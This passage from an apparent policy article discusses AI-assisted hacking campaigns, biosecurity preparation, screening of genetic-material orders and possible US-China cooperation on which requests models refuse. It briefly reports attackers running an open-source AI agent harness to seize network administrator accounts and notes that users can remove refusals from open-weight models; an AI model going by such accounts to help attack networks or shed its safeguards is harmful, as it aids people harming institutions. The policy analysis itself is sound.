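In software, defenders can sometimes move as fast as attackers, because the model that finds a flaw can often suggest a fix. Meyers believes organisations can still detect and stop attacks by AI agents if they have a clear view of their systems and monitor them round the clock.

Many organisations can't do this. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky found a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and later installed an agent from CyberStrikeAI, another open-source harness. Within three to four days they controlled the network administrators' accounts. A university with nobody on duty at the weekend could miss the whole attack. Some hospitals and factories also depend on machines whose makers no longer issue fixes.

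Defences against disease take much longer. Britain and the United States authorised their first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the 4-to-7-month lag. Researchers also can't make a vaccine against an attack until they know which germ the attacker will use.

Stockpiles of masks, cleaner indoor air and regular testing of wastewater protect against many diseases, but governments need years to pay for them and put them in place. A government that waited until a closed model had shown a dangerous ability in biology would probably start too late. The long preparation time is also a good reason to keep the weights of such a model private for longer than those of a model that is merely good at hacking.

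Policy can deny access to materials as well as models. Michael O'Hanlon, responding to Chan, notes that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes some weapons easier to monitor, and that a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention has been hard to achieve. He still sees promise in screening people who seek advanced tools for making genetic material. A supplier can check an order and the customer, whichever AI model the customer has consulted. Screening fits well with Resolution 1540, which already requires states to control materials related to biological weapons. However, nearly every supplier would have to take part, because a terrorist could buy from any that didn't check.

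### What the United States and China could do together

Chan proposes common American and Chinese guidelines on which hacking, chemical and biological requests models should refuse. Criminals would then gain less by switching between the two countries' models. He also suggests that the governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their requests and patterns in their behaviour. This could help in cases like the Korean bank attacks, where a suspect who may live in China used Chinese and American models against victims in a third country, so no single company or police force could easily see the whole campaign.

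Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, agrees that the two countries should cooperate, but sets conditions. They should focus on specific dangers and leave ideology aside, begin with small steps such as parallel safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions, and avoid holding back development in poorer countries. Qi also argues that the worst risks come from combinations of circumstances, with AI tools for biology most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. If he is right, helping a country supervise its laboratories could prevent as much harm as restricting a model.

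Shared rules on refusals would have little effect on open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. The two governments would also need to agree on what developers should leave out of training and which models they should not publish. Ding and Anderson report that China's top economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

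Governments will find it difficult to agree on hacking because they hack too. CrowdStrike and Microsoft attribute two of the autumn's ARTEX campaigns to groups linked to China, and American officials will be reluctant to reveal how they detect such groups. Neither the Chinese nor the American government would gain from a terrorist having a biological weapon, so they could begin by agreeing how suppliers should screen orders for genetic material and how developers should test models for biological risks. Neither measure requires sharing intelligence.
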